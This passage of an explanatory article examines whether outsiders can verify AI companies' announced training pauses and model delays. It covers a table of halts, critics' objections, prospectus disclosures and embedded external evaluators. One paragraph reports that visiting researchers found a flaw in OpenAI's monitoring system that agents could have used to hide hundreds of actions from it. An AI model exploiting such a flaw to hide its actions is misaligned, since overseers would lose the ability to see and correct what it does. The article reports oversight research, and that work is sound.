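This list probably exaggerates the importance of incidents. After a public break-in, a company needs to reassure customers and officials, so it has a reason to announce a pause. A company that postpones a model after a worrying test has less reason to tell anyone, and outsiders may mistake the delay for an ordinary schedule change. Some warning signs may also have led to no halt and never become public.

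### Can anyone outside check?

Outsiders can usually see whether a product is available. They have much more trouble seeing what happens in training.

| Halt | Length | Who decided | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Withdrawn after about three days | OpenAI | The change in behaviour |
| Open-weight model | About three weeks | OpenAI | The release date and the later safety study |
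| Mythos Preview | About four months | Anthropic | The restricted access, but not the February start |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About 18 days | White House | The suspension and its end |
| OpenAI's research runs | Varied by run | OpenAI | Very little |
| OpenAI's August pauses | Two weeks, longer for some work | OpenAI | Very little |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Several weeks | Anthropic | Very little |
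| Muse | Not known | Meta | Very little |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | OpenAI | Very little, and the restart only afterwards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | OpenAI | That the release did not happen |
| Next Claude model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | The disclosure in the prospectus |

Gina Neff, who runs a technology centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement of a pause "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. She asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but said the details and follow-through would matter.

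Tech Trenches makes a more detailed case against Anthropic's delay. No one outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and Anthropic itself decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. The blog makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. Safety research is exempt from the wait, Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and it hasn't promised to publish a log of which jobs used the model.

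Another LessWrong commenter suggested that the delay could be real but unimportant. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models, it might have planned to spend the next weeks on RL anyway, so the start date could slip by six weeks with little effect on the next product. The company could rule this out by showing an outsider its earlier schedule for both kinds of training.

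Anthropic's private lobbying also differed from Amodei's public proposals. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Department of Commerce could have asked a judge to halt a model under the draft, and only to prevent an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. At the end of November, Amodei proposed much broader blocking powers. He may have changed his mind in six weeks, or the draft may have been a compromise that Anthropic thought could pass.

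Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus before Amodei's essay, so critics can fairly object to presenting it as news. But the prospectus is also the best public evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement there would expose the company to lawsuits. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus is weaker evidence about the motive, since investors would care about the cost of a delay whatever the reason for it.

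Staff are another check, because dozens of people would know if a company announced a pause and secretly carried on. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected that someone would report it. An employee would find it harder to show that a genuine delay was shorter than it sounded, or that the company had declared its safeguards adequate too soon, than to expose an outright lie.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He has also promised to stop if AI can't be built safely, but Mowshowitz objects in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out and then act on it. Anthropic's halts show that it will accept some losses, but not whether Amodei would keep a promise whose conditions have never been met.

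Outside evaluators could check much more by working inside a company. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, a period that included the start of its pauses. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They studied the monitoring system and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI might not have found it alone.

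The terms of the visit show how much control a company can keep over an outside evaluation. OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators, who worked on company devices they couldn't take away. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

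METR also worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, probably including the period when the company decided to delay its next model. METR's published estimate concerned the speed of AI progress, and Tech Trenches says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Evaluators with that kind of access could confirm a delay fairly easily if they saw the schedule before the company changed it and could check afterwards what its computers had been doing. They could confirm the end of a pause in the same way.

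Companies have also begun to publish their pretraining loss, which tracks progress by measuring how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss over time in November 2026. He proposed that each developer set limits based on loss and other measures, and cross them only once it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own curve, and noted that companies rarely share such data.

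A published loss curve could show that a company had stopped improving its pretrained models for a year, but it would be poor evidence of a six-week delay, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and the company supplies the figures. Kaplan also points out that loss doesn't depend on RL, so OpenAI's RL pauses in August and September would not have appeared on the curve.
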